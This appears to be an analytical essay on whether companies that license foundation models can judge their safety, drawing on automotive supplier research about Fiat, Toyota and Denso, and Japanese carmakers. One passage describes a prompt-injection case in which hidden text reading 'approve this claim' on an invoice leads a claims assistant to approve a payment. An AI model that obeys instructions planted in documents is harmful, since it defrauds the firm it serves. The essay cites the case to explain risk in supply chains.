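# Can firms that build on other companies' AI models judge whether those models are safe?

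## What a deployer licenses and what judging its safety takes

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, which other firms build into their own products. Few organisations can afford the data, computing power and specialist staff needed to train one, so most firms that want the technology license it. The provider is the company that trains and supplies the model. The deployer is the firm that puts it into its own product or operations, such as a hospital that uses it to summarise patient notes or a bank that uses it to check loan documents. The EU's AI Act draws the line between the two somewhat differently. The deployer answers to its customers, and often to a regulator, for the product, even though another company made its most important part.

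Like firms that build on other companies' AI models, integrators such as carmakers have for decades assembled products from parts that suppliers designed. Studies of the car industry suggest that firms that outsource the design of a part tend to lose the knowledge they need to judge that part. Whether the same holds for AI models depends on what a deployer licenses and what judging a model involves.

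### From the provider to the customer

Suppose an insurer wants an assistant for home-insurance claims. A customer uploads photographs of a flooded kitchen and a plumber's invoice. The assistant compares them with the policy, asks for anything missing, and recommends that the insurer pay the claim, refuse it, or pass it to a human adjuster. The insurer would get this assistant through a chain of companies, which is a common arrangement.

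*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, describes a chain that starts with the developer, which creates and trains the model. One or more companies then adapt it for a particular use. A professional user, such as a bank, produces output with it, and the recipient at the end of the chain is affected by that output without having had any part in producing it. (The study's "user" is the insurer here; it reserves "deployer" for the companies in between.) The middle of the chain can include several kinds of company. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, separates model adapters, who train a model further on additional data, from the hosting services that run it and the developers who write applications around it.

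So the insurer may never deal with the provider. It might buy from a software vendor that has adapted the model to insurance and runs it on a third company's cloud. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists thousands of such ties, collected from public documents. In one of them, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model. A client of IBM can then depend on a model from a company it has no contract with.

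### What the licence includes

Firms mostly use these models through an application programming interface, or API. The insurer's software sends the claim to the model on the provider's servers and gets an answer back, and the insurer pays for each call. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) described the usual terms in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. Smaller customers, at least, got a standard-form contract that let the provider change, withdraw or cancel the service at will and disclaimed the provider's legal accountability for what happened through it. Customers typically had no access to the model itself and often lacked information about its specification, training, testing and validation. Since providers update their models regularly, even a customer that had learned something about one version might not notice that the next was different, or might lack the staff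 to assess it again.

The alternative is to download the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's output. An insurer with the weights can run the model on its own machines, freeze the version it tested and train the model further. But open release usually comes with licence conditions, which may depend on the number of users or their location, and often only the weights are released. Partnership on AI names OLMo and Pythia, two models from non-profit laboratories, as more open than Meta's Llama 3 because their makers released more components and restricted use less. With either kind of access, the deployer may also get a model card, which is the provider's description of the model's intended uses and known limits. Model cards vary considerably in what they cover, and Partnership on AI lists insufficient documentation among the reasons why no one takes responsibility.

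An insurer that dislikes the terms has limited room to bargain. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to unequal dependence, since an application may stop working without the provider, while the provider has many other customers. Cen and colleagues provide figures on how few companies are in the provider's position. Starting from 36 model providers, they searched the public record from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. They then measured how unevenly those relationships were distributed among companies over the whole period.

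| Part of the network | Companies | Relationships held by the best-connected 10% | Equally connected companies that would give the same concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| One company supplying another | 1,705 | 79.2% | 39.7 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |

The last column is the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the companies' squared shares. The 1,204 companies in the models part of the network are about as concentrated as 28 equal ones would be. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic have the most supply ties. Concentration has risen since the end of 2023, even as the number of companies grew.

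These figures are monthly counts of publicly reported relationships. They don't measure revenue or how many deployers rely on a given model, and because the search began with 36 providers, it was bound to find providers at the centre. Cen and colleagues think weighting by revenue would probably increase the measured concentration. The figures are good evidence that a few companies are central to the industry, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be for any particular insurer to switch.

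### Why a deployer may not know of a risk

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing about companies further along. This is true in both directions. The provider of the claims model, for example, has no particular reason to know that someone is using it on images of flooded kitchens. But a risk assessment needs facts about how the model was made and how people use it, and often no single company has both.

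Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated firm may be unaware of a risk that a company further up the chain has built in. First, that company may know about the risk but keep it secret. The insurer's vendor, for example, may have found that the model misreads handwritten invoices and treated the finding as commercially confidential. Second, the company that created the risk may not have noticed it. Third, and most awkward for a buyer, the risk may come from a combination of decisions that are each harmless alone. For example, a model may tend to follow instructions it finds inside documents, and a vendor may set its system to approve small claims automatically. Together, these would let a claimant get a small claim approved by typing "approve this claim" in pale grey at the foot of an invoice, and neither company would find a mistake by testing only its own part.

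System prompts, the standing instructions a company places ahead of whatever the user types, are an example of the same problem. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add a system prompt but can see only its own, and that these additions can change a model's behaviour significantly. The provider might tell the model to avoid accusing people of dishonesty while the vendor tells it to flag suspicious claims. The insurer would see the effect of these conflicting instructions in its refusals, but would see neither instruction.

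### The knowledge a buyer needs

In *Architectural Innovation*, a study of why established manufacturers struggle with seemingly small changes in a product, Henderson and Clark (1990) distinguished two kinds of knowledge a maker needs. Component knowledge covers the idea behind each part and how the maker has carried it out. Architectural knowledge covers how the parts fit together into a whole. In their example of a room fan, understanding electric motors is component knowledge, while understanding how motor size, blade dimensions and airflow affect one another is architectural knowledge. A maker of large ceiling fans that turns to portable ones will find the motors familiar but the interactions new.

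For the claims assistant, component knowledge means knowing what went into the model's training and on which inputs it goes wrong. Architectural knowledge means knowing how the model works with the policy database, the payment system and the adjusters who read its recommendations. The insurer can build architectural knowledge by itself, but it has to get most of the component knowledge from someone else.

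How bad that is depends on why the firm is buying. Fine and Whitney (1996), in *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?*, separated dependence for capacity from dependence for knowledge. A firm that depends on a supplier for capacity could make the part itself but buys it to save time, money or space. A firm that depends on a supplier for knowledge lacks the skill to make the part. In their example, an American company made half-shafts, which connect the transmission to the wheels in a front-wheel-drive car, for its own cars and for competitors. An American customer sent it basic requirements such as torque, while a Japanese customer also sent a detailed set of tests. Only the Japanese customer could have said what was wrong with a shaft. Its engineers made similar shafts themselves, so when a design failed a test, they steered the supplier towards an answer they already had.

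Nearly every deployer of a foundation model is in the American customer's position, though that position can still be workable. Fine and Whitney also describe the Kittyhawk, a very small disk drive from the early 1990s. Hewlett-Packard set its requirements and wrote its operating software, while other companies designed the motor, the platters and the heads. Hewlett-Packard felt safe because it depended on others only for knowledge of the components and kept the knowledge of the system. A deployer that defends its reliance on a licensed model is making roughly the same argument, which is reasonable but works best when the buyer can write down what each part must do.

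Even if a provider disclosed more, a deployer may not know enough to interpret it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially rests largely on what the firm already knows. One of their examples is that students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had learned Pascal first. Similarly, an insurer whose staff have never tested a model can read in a model card that it scored 92% on some benchmark and have no idea whether to be reassured. Cohen and Levinthal also argued that a firm which fails to invest in a field early may be unable to catch up later. They were writing about innovation, so applying their argument to judging safety is an analogy, but the need to know something in order to learn more does not obviously depend on the purpose of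 the learning.

### Whether a model is a module

*The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) defines product architecture as the scheme that allocates a product's functions to its physical components. A modular architecture has standard interfaces, so a buyer can combine components from different companies. Fine and Whitney give the example of a home stereo, with speakers from one company and a CD player from another. An aeroplane is the opposite, because a wing and an engine bought separately off the shelf can't be expected to work together.

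Whether a part is separable or bound up with everything around it matters most to a firm that depends on suppliers for knowledge. If the part is separable, Fine and Whitney see a commercial danger, because suppliers who know as much as the buyer may supplant it. They rate the situation worst when the part is bound up with the rest, and the buyer understands neither what it is buying nor how to integrate it.

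A licensed model connects much like the stereo. It takes in text and returns text, and an engineer can often exchange one provider's API for another's quickly. But the standard covers only the interface. No specification lists what the model will do with every claim, as a data sheet does for a loudspeaker's response to a signal, and a replacement that fits the same interface may refuse different customers. Cobbe and colleagues note that statistical guarantees about separate components may fail once someone combines them, and that different companies may have evaluated their components against different threats. For safety, the claims model is therefore closer to the wing than to the stereo, and a deployer can't judge its safety by how easily it connects.

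### Four abilities

Fine and Whitney rank the skills of a buyer on a ladder. Near the top are the ones every buyer needs, such as writing a competent specification and verifying that the item meets it. Further down come helping the supplier technically, improving the item after delivery and, at the bottom, making it in-house. For a deployer of an AI model, competence comes down to four abilities:

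- Specifying what safe behaviour is, precisely enough that someone can check it. The insurer knows its policies and its law better than any provider, so it starts with an advantage. Still, a person who has never heard of instructions hidden in invoices will not write a requirement against them.
- Testing for that behaviour, on the deployer's own data and in its own conditions of use.
- Interpreting the results. Suppose the assistant handles 300 randomly chosen old claims without one error. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 1,000 mistakes a year for an insurer with 100,000 claims. The figure also assumes that future claims resemble the old ones, and that the old ones were not in the training data.
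- Responding when the model changes or fails. This means noticing, falling back on human adjusters, finding the cause and getting it repaired. An API customer can rewrite its own prompt or add a filter, but only the provider can repair the model.

A firm can have some of these abilities without the others. It may test diligently but misread the results, or understand a failure but be unable to fix it. Fine and Whitney leave open how much of the lower part of the ladder a firm must keep in order to do the upper part well. When in doubt, they favour keeping technical capability, because firms with little of it tend to get lost when an industry changes. They call their views "somewhat speculative" and base them largely on anecdotes and interviews. They also list the drawbacks of keeping too much in-house, including heavy investment and internal suppliers that grow complacent without competition.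 An insurer, for example, could not reasonably train its own foundation model just to become a better customer for one.

### Competence and responsibility

A firm can be able to judge a model without having to answer for its failures, or have to answer for them without being able to judge it. A testing laboratory may know exactly why the assistant refuses certain claims but owe the claimants nothing, while the insurer may owe them compensation but be unable to explain the refusals. As an insurer, it can estimate the loss from a failure and set money aside to cover it, but it needs the four abilities to prevent the failure.

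Reed and colleagues say regulators tend to assign responsibility on the assumption that the regulated firm can predict and control the risks of its activity, an assumption that weakens as other companies hold more of the knowledge and AI systems act with less human approval. They propose keeping the regulated firm primarily responsible while also holding the companies upstream of it accountable, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft paid for the research, though the proposal would add to the duties of companies in its position. The proposal would also require someone to establish what each company knew, when most companies in the chain cannot see beyond those they deal with directly.

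## Japanese carmakers and the parts their suppliers designed

Fine and Whitney based their advice to buyers largely on anecdotes and interviews. Akira Takeishi, a management researcher at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, tested part of it with data from the Japanese car industry in *Knowledge Partitioning in the Interfirm Division of Labor*, published in *Organization Science* in 2002. He distinguished between who does the work on a part (task partitioning) and who understands it (knowledge partitioning). A carmaker can hand over the work and still understand the part. Takeishi asked whether carmakers that kept this understanding got better parts, and how they kept it.

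The study covers black-box parts, for which the carmaker sets the requirements and the supplier does the detailed design. This arrangement shortened development and saved engineering hours in Japan, and American and European carmakers adopted similar arrangements. Helper and Kuan report that 70% of car-parts suppliers contributed to design in 2011, up from 48% in 1989.

In the second revision of the article, Takeishi (2001) cites a 1995 survey by Jeffrey Liker and colleagues in which about 22% of American subsystem suppliers complained that their customers lacked technical knowledge, compared with about 9% of Japanese suppliers and only about 5% of Toyota's. American suppliers may have been more willing to complain, but the differences suggest that some carmakers that outsource design end up with more technical knowledge than others.

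### How Takeishi measured knowledge

Takeishi looked for suppliers that sold the same part to at least seven Japanese carmakers, including four of the five largest, because their engineers could compare customers. Fifteen qualified and nine agreed to take part. In 1997 each supplier picked one recent black-box project for each of its major customers, and the engineer who knew the project best, often its chief engineer, filled in the questionnaire. The 45 projects covered parts for engines, brakes, chassis, bodies and electrical systems. On average, the suppliers made 73% of the detailed drawings.

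The respondents rated the carmaker's engineers on 18 elements of knowledge, from 1 (much lower than the supplier's own people) to 5 (much higher). Fifteen elements concerned the part itself, such as its materials, core technology, durability and manufacturing costs. The other three concerned how the part fitted physically with other parts, how it worked with them, and how easily the carmaker could install it. A statistical grouping of the answers produced this split, which Takeishi matched to Henderson and Clark's distinction between component and architectural knowledge.

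The outcome measured was the design quality of the finished part. Respondents rated 13 aspects of it, including performance, weight, cost, durability and coordination with other parts. For each aspect, they said how satisfied they were and how the part compared with equivalent parts in competing cars.

Some suppliers are better than others, and some parts are easier to design. To remove these differences, Takeishi subtracted each supplier's average from its scores:

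X*ᵢⱼ = Xᵢⱼ − X̄ⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is the score that supplier j gave for its project with carmaker i, and X̄ⱼ is supplier j's average score over all its projects. If a brake supplier rated one customer's engineers at 4 and its average rating was 3, that customer's adjusted score was +1. The analysis therefore compares carmakers that bought the same kind of part from the same supplier.

### What the regressions found

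The first draft, Takeishi (1999), gives the coefficients for each kind of knowledge. They come from four regressions that also controlled for how often the two companies visited each other, how early they solved problems together, and several other factors.

| Carmaker's knowledge | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds combined | 0.297 | 0.137 | below 0.05 |
| Component | 0.115 | 0.095 | above 0.10 |
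| Architectural | 0.173 | 0.081 | below 0.05 |
| Both kinds combined, extra effect with new technology | 1.274 | 0.484 | below 0.05 |
| Component, extra effect with new technology | 0.683 | 0.352 | below 0.10 |
| Architectural, extra effect with new technology | 0.579 | 0.476 | above 0.10 |

According to the first row, a carmaker whose engineers scored one point higher on knowledge got a part that scored about 0.3 points higher on design quality. "New technology" means that the supplier described the part's design or manufacturing process as technologically new to its own company.

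Takeishi's central finding is that the knowledge a carmaker needs depends on how new the technology is. In ordinary projects, architectural knowledge mattered more, since the supplier already understood the part and only the carmaker understood the car. When the technology was new to the supplier, the carmaker's component knowledge mattered more, because nobody understood the part well yet and the two companies had to work out its problems together. One supplier's sales manager said that one carmaker, which had recently begun to leave more of the design to suppliers, could not evaluate the newest version of the part and always introduced new components later than its leading competitors.

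The link between knowledge and better parts is statistically significant even with 45 projects, and so is the strengthening of that link when the technology was new. It is much less certain whether component or architectural knowledge mattered more. The gap between their coefficients is smaller than the standard error of either, both for projects in general and for the extra effect of new technology. The fullest regression also has ten explanatory variables, which is a lot for 45 projects. In the 1999 draft, the extra effect of component knowledge when the technology was new was 50% larger than that of architectural knowledge, on a standardised scale. In the 2001 revision it was 100% larger, so the estimate was evidently sensitive to how Takeishi prepared the data.

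Foundation models resemble the new-technology projects more than the ordinary ones, because providers are still learning how their own models fail. If the finding does carry over to AI, deployers would most need component knowledge, which is the kind they have least of.

### How much the ratings can show

The same engineer judged both the customer's knowledge and the quality of the part. An engineer who remembered a project fondly might have rated both generously, which would produce a correlation even if knowledge had no effect on quality. Takeishi acknowledges that such ratings may be biased but argues that suppliers were in the best position to observe their customers' knowledge, and that they were judging another company in strict confidence. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't address the possibility that an engineer's feelings about a project influenced both ratings.

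The suppliers also chose which projects to report. Takeishi warns that the sample was not random and may represent best practice, or just the projects that respondents knew enough about. Every supplier had also designed and made the part for each customer for more than ten years.

The study's biggest limitation as evidence about safety is its outcome measure, which covers 13 aspects of a part. Two of them, durability and manufacturing quality, are relevant to safety, but the list also includes low cost, light weight and fit to customers' tastes. A part could score well on most of the list and still fail dangerously after some years on the road. So although the study is evidence that knowledgeable buyers get better designs, it is at most indirect evidence that they catch dangerous ones.

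Parts were also better when the two companies visited each other more often, when they worked on problems together early, and when the supplier depended on the carmaker for more of its sales. Takeishi explains the last result by suggesting that suppliers may put their more capable engineers on important customers' projects. The insurer in the earlier example, with its standard contract, has none of these advantages.

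### What happens when the supplier does more of the design

In March 1999 Takeishi, Takahiro Fujimoto and Takashi Matsuo surveyed Japanese suppliers again, this time asking them to rate how much their main customer knew about the part, from 1 (not very much) to 5 (very much). The 1999 draft gives the average ratings, grouped by who had developed the part.

| Who developed the part | Answers | Component knowledge | Architectural knowledge |
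|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | 16 | 4.24 | 4.22 |
| Carmaker did the basic design, supplier the detail | 128 | 3.61 | 3.89 |
| Supplier | 6 | 2.71 | 3.09 |

Carmakers knew less about a part when its supplier did more of the design work. The difference was larger for component knowledge, as one would expect when a carmaker's engineers no longer design the part. But architectural knowledge was lower too, even though coordinating the parts was still largely the carmaker's job. Takeishi thinks this is because the two kinds of knowledge are partly intertwined in a product like a car, where engineers can't fully understand how a part affects those around it without understanding the part itself.

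This is a problem for the idea that a deployer can leave the model to the provider and concentrate on its own system. People who don't know how models fail won't think to look for some of that system's faults, such as its vulnerability to the instructions hidden in the invoice.

The survey compares different parts at a single point in time. Carmakers may have outsourced the parts they already understood least, and if so, outsourcing did not cause all of the difference. The last row also rests on only six answers. However, an engineer at one carmaker described a decline over time. For a few years after suppliers took over some components, the engineer said, the designs were very good. Then the carmaker's own knowledge faded, and quality no longer improved as expected. A firm that judged its outsourcing by those first few years would have concluded that it was going well.

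### How one carmaker kept both kinds of knowledge

Although the carmakers in the study bought from the same suppliers, some knew considerably more than others. One, which Takeishi calls A3 to protect its identity, scored higher on both kinds of knowledge. That is harder than it sounds. Engineers learn architecture by working on different parts of the car and learn a component by staying with it, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. (The correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.15, though not statistically significant.)

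A3 moved its engineers between components and enforced the policy by requiring a move before promotion to manager. Other carmakers wanted to do the same, but their department heads objected to losing experienced people, and their policies became haphazard. All eight A3 engineers Takeishi surveyed had previously designed a component related to their current one, compared with only half at another carmaker, A4.

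Several other practices protected component knowledge at A3:

- Engineers usually moved within one division, such as chassis design, so that what they had learned stayed somewhat relevant.
- A newer career path let engineers who preferred to specialise stay with one component and still be eligible for promotion.
- Engineers wrote design standards and reports of their know-how for their successors, and the company ran training classes on each component. When Takeishi asked another carmaker how its engineers learned about a new component, the answer was "They learn from suppliers."
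- Managers evaluated engineers mainly on what they contributed to the component's technology. Elsewhere this might have encouraged engineers to neglect the rest of the car, but A3 had its rotation policy and unusually powerful product managers to hold each project together.

These practices don't require special equipment or much investment. Takeishi thinks competitors failed to copy them because they take years of consistent enforcement and because engineers under deadline pressure put off writing things down. His evidence, which he calls "somewhat anecdotal", comes from interviews and from a survey of about eight engineers at each carmaker.

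A deployer could copy the written know-how, the training and perhaps the specialist career path. Rotation would be harder, because A3's engineers learned partly from hands-on work on other components, and a deployer such as an insurer has no foundation model of its own for staff to work on. Takeishi is least sure about how engineers learn about work they never do. The interviews suggested that they could learn by questioning suppliers more closely, solving problems jointly with them, and doing "shadow engineering", in which the carmaker does part of the design itself to maintain its skills.

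### Toyota and Denso

Toyota went much further than shadow engineering. *Keiretsu, Governance, and Learning* (Ahmadjian and Lincoln, 2000) uses interviews and Japanese press reports to trace its relationship with the parts maker Denso. Toyota spun off Denso in 1949, and it became one of the world's largest parts makers. Toyota still owned about a quarter of it in 1999. Toyota bought a number of important electrical and electronic parts only from Denso, which broke its own rule of having two suppliers for everything.

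This worked while the parts were simple and separate, like starters and generators. Toyota negotiated price reductions with its suppliers twice a year, using its own detailed estimates of their costs. Its engineers understood the technology behind most parts, if not every detail of the design, and could tell whether a supplier's figures were plausible. As electronics grew more complex and spread into every system of the car, Toyota found it increasingly hard to evaluate Denso's work. A 1994 report from a research institute of Japan's trade ministry also attributed carmakers' moves into electronics to their need to be able to evaluate the parts.

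At the end of the 1980s Toyota opened an electronics plant at Hirose. Toyota hired new graduates and, unusually for a Japanese company, mid-career engineers, until electrical engineers made up 10% of its engineers and 30% of its new engineering recruits. Engineers from Denso helped teach the first training courses. Six came to teach in 1994 and none in 1995, by which time relations between the companies had cooled. A Toyota personnel manager said the company had "graduated from the Denso phase."

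Toyota nevertheless remained a large customer. In 1997 Denso still supplied half of Toyota's electronic components and was the only source of some simpler parts, such as alternators and starters. Toyota had reduced its reliance on Denso mainly in advanced systems such as antilock brakes and traction control. Toyota's engineers told Ahmadjian and Lincoln that discussions with Denso had improved because Toyota's people no longer asked naive questions. Denso's managers were less impressed, because they thought Toyota was learning existing electronics while Denso was developing the next generation.

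The case supports Fine and Whitney's view that a firm can regain knowledge while it continues to buy, and it shows how expensive that can be, even for a very large company with a stake in its supplier. Toyota's motives were largely commercial. It suspected that Denso was managing its cost information, and while the plant was being built, a Toyota manager looked forward to pushing Denso's prices down. Toyota also wanted skills for new businesses. Ahmadjian and Lincoln do not report whether Toyota became better at finding dangerous faults.

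In 1997 engineers at Hirose said that Toyota might scale the operation back once it had mastered the technology, since Denso remained cheaper and more flexible. Toyota did so in April 2020, when Denso took over the production and development of electronic components at Hirose, along with the drawings and equipment, under a contract that Toyota (2019) had announced. Toyota said it wanted to eliminate duplicate work within its group. It did not say that it had learned enough, so the transfer is poor evidence that the 1997 plan had worked.

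Many of the people who knew the technology went to Denso too. Toyota planned to keep some contact with the field through a new company with Denso that would develop the next generation of in-vehicle semiconductors (Toyota, 2019). In Toyota Times' *To an all-new "Hirose"* (2020), Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, told the plant's staff that software would decide who won and lost in the car industry, and that Toyota needed Denso for "software-first" car-making. Toyoda was also on Denso's board, whereas few deployers have a seat on the board of the company whose AI model they use.

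### Patents, aircraft engines and memory chips

Lee and Veloso, in *Interfirm innovation under uncertainty* (2008), studied carmakers' and suppliers' patents on emission controls, a record that does not depend on anyone's opinion. They classified the patents as component or architectural innovations. Regulators in the United States and elsewhere sometimes required cleaner cars than existing technology allowed, and Lee and Veloso used such rules from 1970 to 1998 to identify periods when firms were unsure what would work. Suppliers dominated component innovation, and carmakers led in architectural innovation. Carmakers' and suppliers' knowledge overlapped more in uncertain periods, as one would expect from Takeishi's finding.

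The overlap came more clearly from the suppliers, which moved into architectural innovation. Carmakers were shifting towards component innovation throughout, and uncertainty made a difference only relative to that trend. *Knowledge-partitioning and inter-firm innovation* (Lee and Veloso, 2005), an earlier version of the paper, made the simpler claim that carmakers expanded into components whenever they met uncertainty. Patents are also a demanding measure of knowledge because they record what a firm invented, and an engineer can be a good judge of a catalytic converter without having patented one.

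Takeishi suggested that buyers of products more modular than cars might need less knowledge. This could help deployers, since licensed models are modular at least in their interfaces. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engines, whose control systems went digital in the early 1980s. They concluded that firms which combine many technologies need to know about more than they make themselves, because the technologies develop at different speeds and the parts can affect one another in ways nobody predicted. Both reasons apply to the insurer, whose licensed model may change several times a year while its payment system stays the same for a decade.

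Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital*, disputes the history given by Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt. Digital technology entered engine controls gradually, before the supposed break, and major advances in engines alternated with major advances in controls. Mukai therefore rejects their explanation of why engine makers and control suppliers came to work together less closely. This weakens their advice that firms should know more than they make less than it weakens their history. If engines and controls advanced alternately, they developed unevenly, which is one of the conditions under which they say firms need the extra knowledge.

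The largest test comes from the memory chip industry, which Kapoor and Adner (2012) followed through 12 generations of chips between 1974 and 2005 in *What Firms Make vs. What They Know*. Firms that made their own components generally brought each new generation to market faster, especially when the change was in how the components fitted together. Many firms that bought components had also built up knowledge of them. This knowledge helped firms that bought every component much more than firms that made some and bought others. Most deployers make no part of the models they license, so they resemble the chip makers that benefited most from this knowledge. But Kapoor and Adner measured speed to market, and a deployer can quickly launch a product it has not properly checked.

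## Fiat's loss and recovery of engineering knowledge

Toyota had the money to open a plant and hire engineers when it could no longer judge Denso's electronics. The Italian carmaker Fiat was close to bankruptcy in the early 2000s when it found a much wider gap in its own knowledge. It had outsourced more design than almost any other carmaker, and it had to relearn the work while suppliers still did much of it.

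Takeishi's survey covered one point in time, whereas *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017) draws on interviews conducted from 1997 to 2008. The 79 interviews, about 145 hours in all, were with managers and engineers at Fiat, its two research centres and 16 of its direct suppliers. The supplier interviews are valuable because a buyer may not notice what knowledge it has lost.

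### How Fiat stopped designing parts

At the end of the 1980s, Fiat designed about 70% of the value of its cars itself. *The (vertical) network firm as a political coalition* (Whitford and Zirpoli, 2009) reports that by the mid-1990s suppliers designed about 70%, and up to 85% for some models. The 85% includes work by suppliers that Fiat owned, such as Magneti Marelli. Fiat still designed the engines and sheet metal, but little else. For example, it no longer had anyone who designed dashboards, only engineers who dealt with the dashboard suppliers.

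Fiat wanted to spend less on research facilities and to use what suppliers knew about new technology, especially electronics. Its managers assumed that a car was modular enough for Fiat to specialise in the architecture. Much of the management literature of the time recommended such specialisation. Becker and Zirpoli's *Organising new product development* recounts how Fiat divided the car into 105 systems and outsourced the development of most of them. A manager compared the process to a relay race in which the team responsible for a new model ran second and had "only to integrate the system" it received.

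Unfortunately for Fiat, electronics was making cars less modular. *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) gives the exhaust as an example. Engineers used to design the fuel and air intake, the engine and the exhaust one after another. A carmaker could leave the catalytic converter to a supplier without knowing much about it, because the supplier could optimise it separately. Later cars had oxygen sensors that monitored the converter and software that adjusted the fuel in response. This made the converter part of a loop with the engine, and engineers now needed to understand the whole loop to design any of it well.

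### From vague specifications to redesign

Fiat's engineers had stopped designing most parts, so they gradually lost the knowledge they needed to say precisely what a part should do. They gave suppliers vague, incomplete specifications at the start of a project. Problems with how the parts worked together appeared late, when Fiat tested the whole vehicle and changes were very expensive. Fiat and its suppliers had to redesign parts and negotiate over who would pay. One manager of a development team said that Fiat had expected him to be a "magician". Cars launched late, and Fiat struggled to recover the costs of some of them even when they sold well.

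Fiat's director of vehicle concept and integration told Becker and Zirpoli in 2006 that "you cannot integrate the performance of components you know very little about". An engineer at a supplier said that a customer who had never designed a complex component would never "really control what we do".

Fiat's research centres still employed people who understood the outsourced components in depth, but most of the roughly 3,200 people on development projects, who worked with suppliers every day, did not. Fiat also put its engineers in joint teams with the suppliers' engineers at the same site, but Zirpoli and Becker found that engineers who spent their time managing a project, without serious technical discussions, learned little from the experts sitting next to them. A deployer could have the same problem if it employs a few AI specialists at head office while the people who choose and install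 its models have never adapted or tested one.

Fiat usually fixed the faults before a car went on sale, so the loss of knowledge mostly caused delays and extra expense. Whitford and Zirpoli's interviews include one episode that bears directly on safety. A supplier they spoke to had been responsible for the performance of a car's whole occupant safety system, but it did not design the chassis or the engine layout, which also affect what happens to the occupants in a crash. After an important model passed a frontal crash test, the supplier's engineers met Fiat's to draw lessons for later cars and found that nobody understood why the system had worked. Fiat decided that it couldn't rely on luck next time and took back overall responsibility. The supplier was happy to return to making parts, because the extra responsibility had not been profitable.

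This is one supplier's recollection, but it shows how a firm can pass a test and still be unable to judge the next version of its product. If the insurer's claims assistant passes every test and nobody can explain why, the insurer won't know which changes to the model or the prompt might make it fail.

### Which parts Fiat chose to understand

By the time Fiat's managers accepted that they had outsourced too much, they had, as one of them put it, "no money and no time" to reverse it. In 2005, after a new chief executive and a new chief technology officer arrived, Fiat settled on a way to use the engineers it had. It first asked how much each part affects the aspects of the car that customers value most, such as comfort and handling, and how strongly the part interacts with the rest of the car.

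| | Small effect on what customers value | Large effect on what customers value |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak interaction with the rest of the car** | The supplier develops the part to broad specifications (air conditioning) | The supplier develops the part to very detailed specifications (brakes) |
| **Strong interaction with the rest of the car** | Fiat and the supplier design the system together, and the supplier holds the component knowledge (safety system) | Fiat designs the part in-house (suspension and handling) |

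Previously Fiat had mostly asked which parts a competent supplier could offer. Under the new rule, Fiat considered what it needed to learn itself, and its decision could differ between types of car. It designed the suspension for sports cars, whose buyers care about handling, but not for small, economical cars.

The model the insurer uses largely determines whether customers get a correct decision, and its behaviour depends on the prompt, the policy database and the payment system. Under the rule, it therefore belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, with the parts that Fiat designed itself, but hardly any deployer can design a foundation model.

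The rule is also a weak guide to safety because it ranks parts by what customers value, not by how much harm a failure would do. Zirpoli and Becker mention safety as something car buyers care about, yet Fiat's example of a system with a small effect is the safety system. Fiat's engineers stayed involved in it only because it interacts so much with the rest of the car. A part that works independently and that customers never think about would get broad specifications and little attention, even if its failure could kill someone.

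### Template cars and derivative cars

Fiat still didn't have enough engineers to design the most important parts of every model, so it began to alternate between two kinds of project. In a "template" project, its own engineers designed all the key systems of a car and were responsible for making them work together. Suppliers contributed ideas and components, but Fiat no longer left them to design the systems on their own. Each template project produced a car that went on sale and a set of proven solutions for that type of car, such as a suspension layout for small cars or a door-sealing system for luxury ones.

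Fiat then used these solutions in "derivative" cars of the same type, reusing the parts or resizing them. It could leave most of this work to suppliers, and sometimes it gave an engineering company the whole car to develop. By then Fiat's engineers could write better specifications, use a finished car to show what they wanted, and tell more easily whether a supplier was overcharging.

Fiat also changed some of its contracts to pay suppliers for teaching its engineers specific things, rather than for engineering hours or a finished design. A supplier otherwise has little reason to teach a customer who might use the knowledge to bargain over the price.

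The chief technology officer said that engineers on template projects knew more about components because they had developed the key systems themselves. Becker and Zirpoli conclude that engineers working on products like cars must learn by doing, because they can't get the knowledge they need just by reading about a part or talking to the people who make it. But Zirpoli and Becker add that "learning once in a while is sufficient". If that is right, a firm could outsource most of its work and still be able to judge it by doing the work itself from time to time.

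The system has drawbacks. It needs engineering companies that can develop a whole car, and Fiat had to give them solutions that competitors might copy. It also keeps technical solutions in use for years, so derivative cars may contain outdated technology. Becker and Zirpoli warn that the system might not work at all where technology changes faster than a firm can produce new templates.

### How good the results were

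Fiat cut the development time of some cars from 26 months to 18, and in some cases to 15. The best-known example is the Bravo, a family hatchback launched in 2007. It took 18 months to develop, eight fewer than its predecessor, the Stilo. Zirpoli and Becker present the Bravo as one of the cars derived from the Stilo template.

The dates are a problem for this comparison. The Stilo went on sale in 2001, about four years before Fiat adopted the template system, so Fiat developed it while outsourcing most heavily. The Bravo's faster development therefore can't be due to what Fiat's engineers learned by designing the Stilo under the new rules. CAR magazine's *Fiat Bravo (2007)* points to two simpler reasons: the Bravo used an updated version of the Stilo's platform, and Fiat relied heavily on virtual engineering. The Auto Channel (2008) also credits computer-aided design, and says the 18 months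 ran from the design freeze to production.

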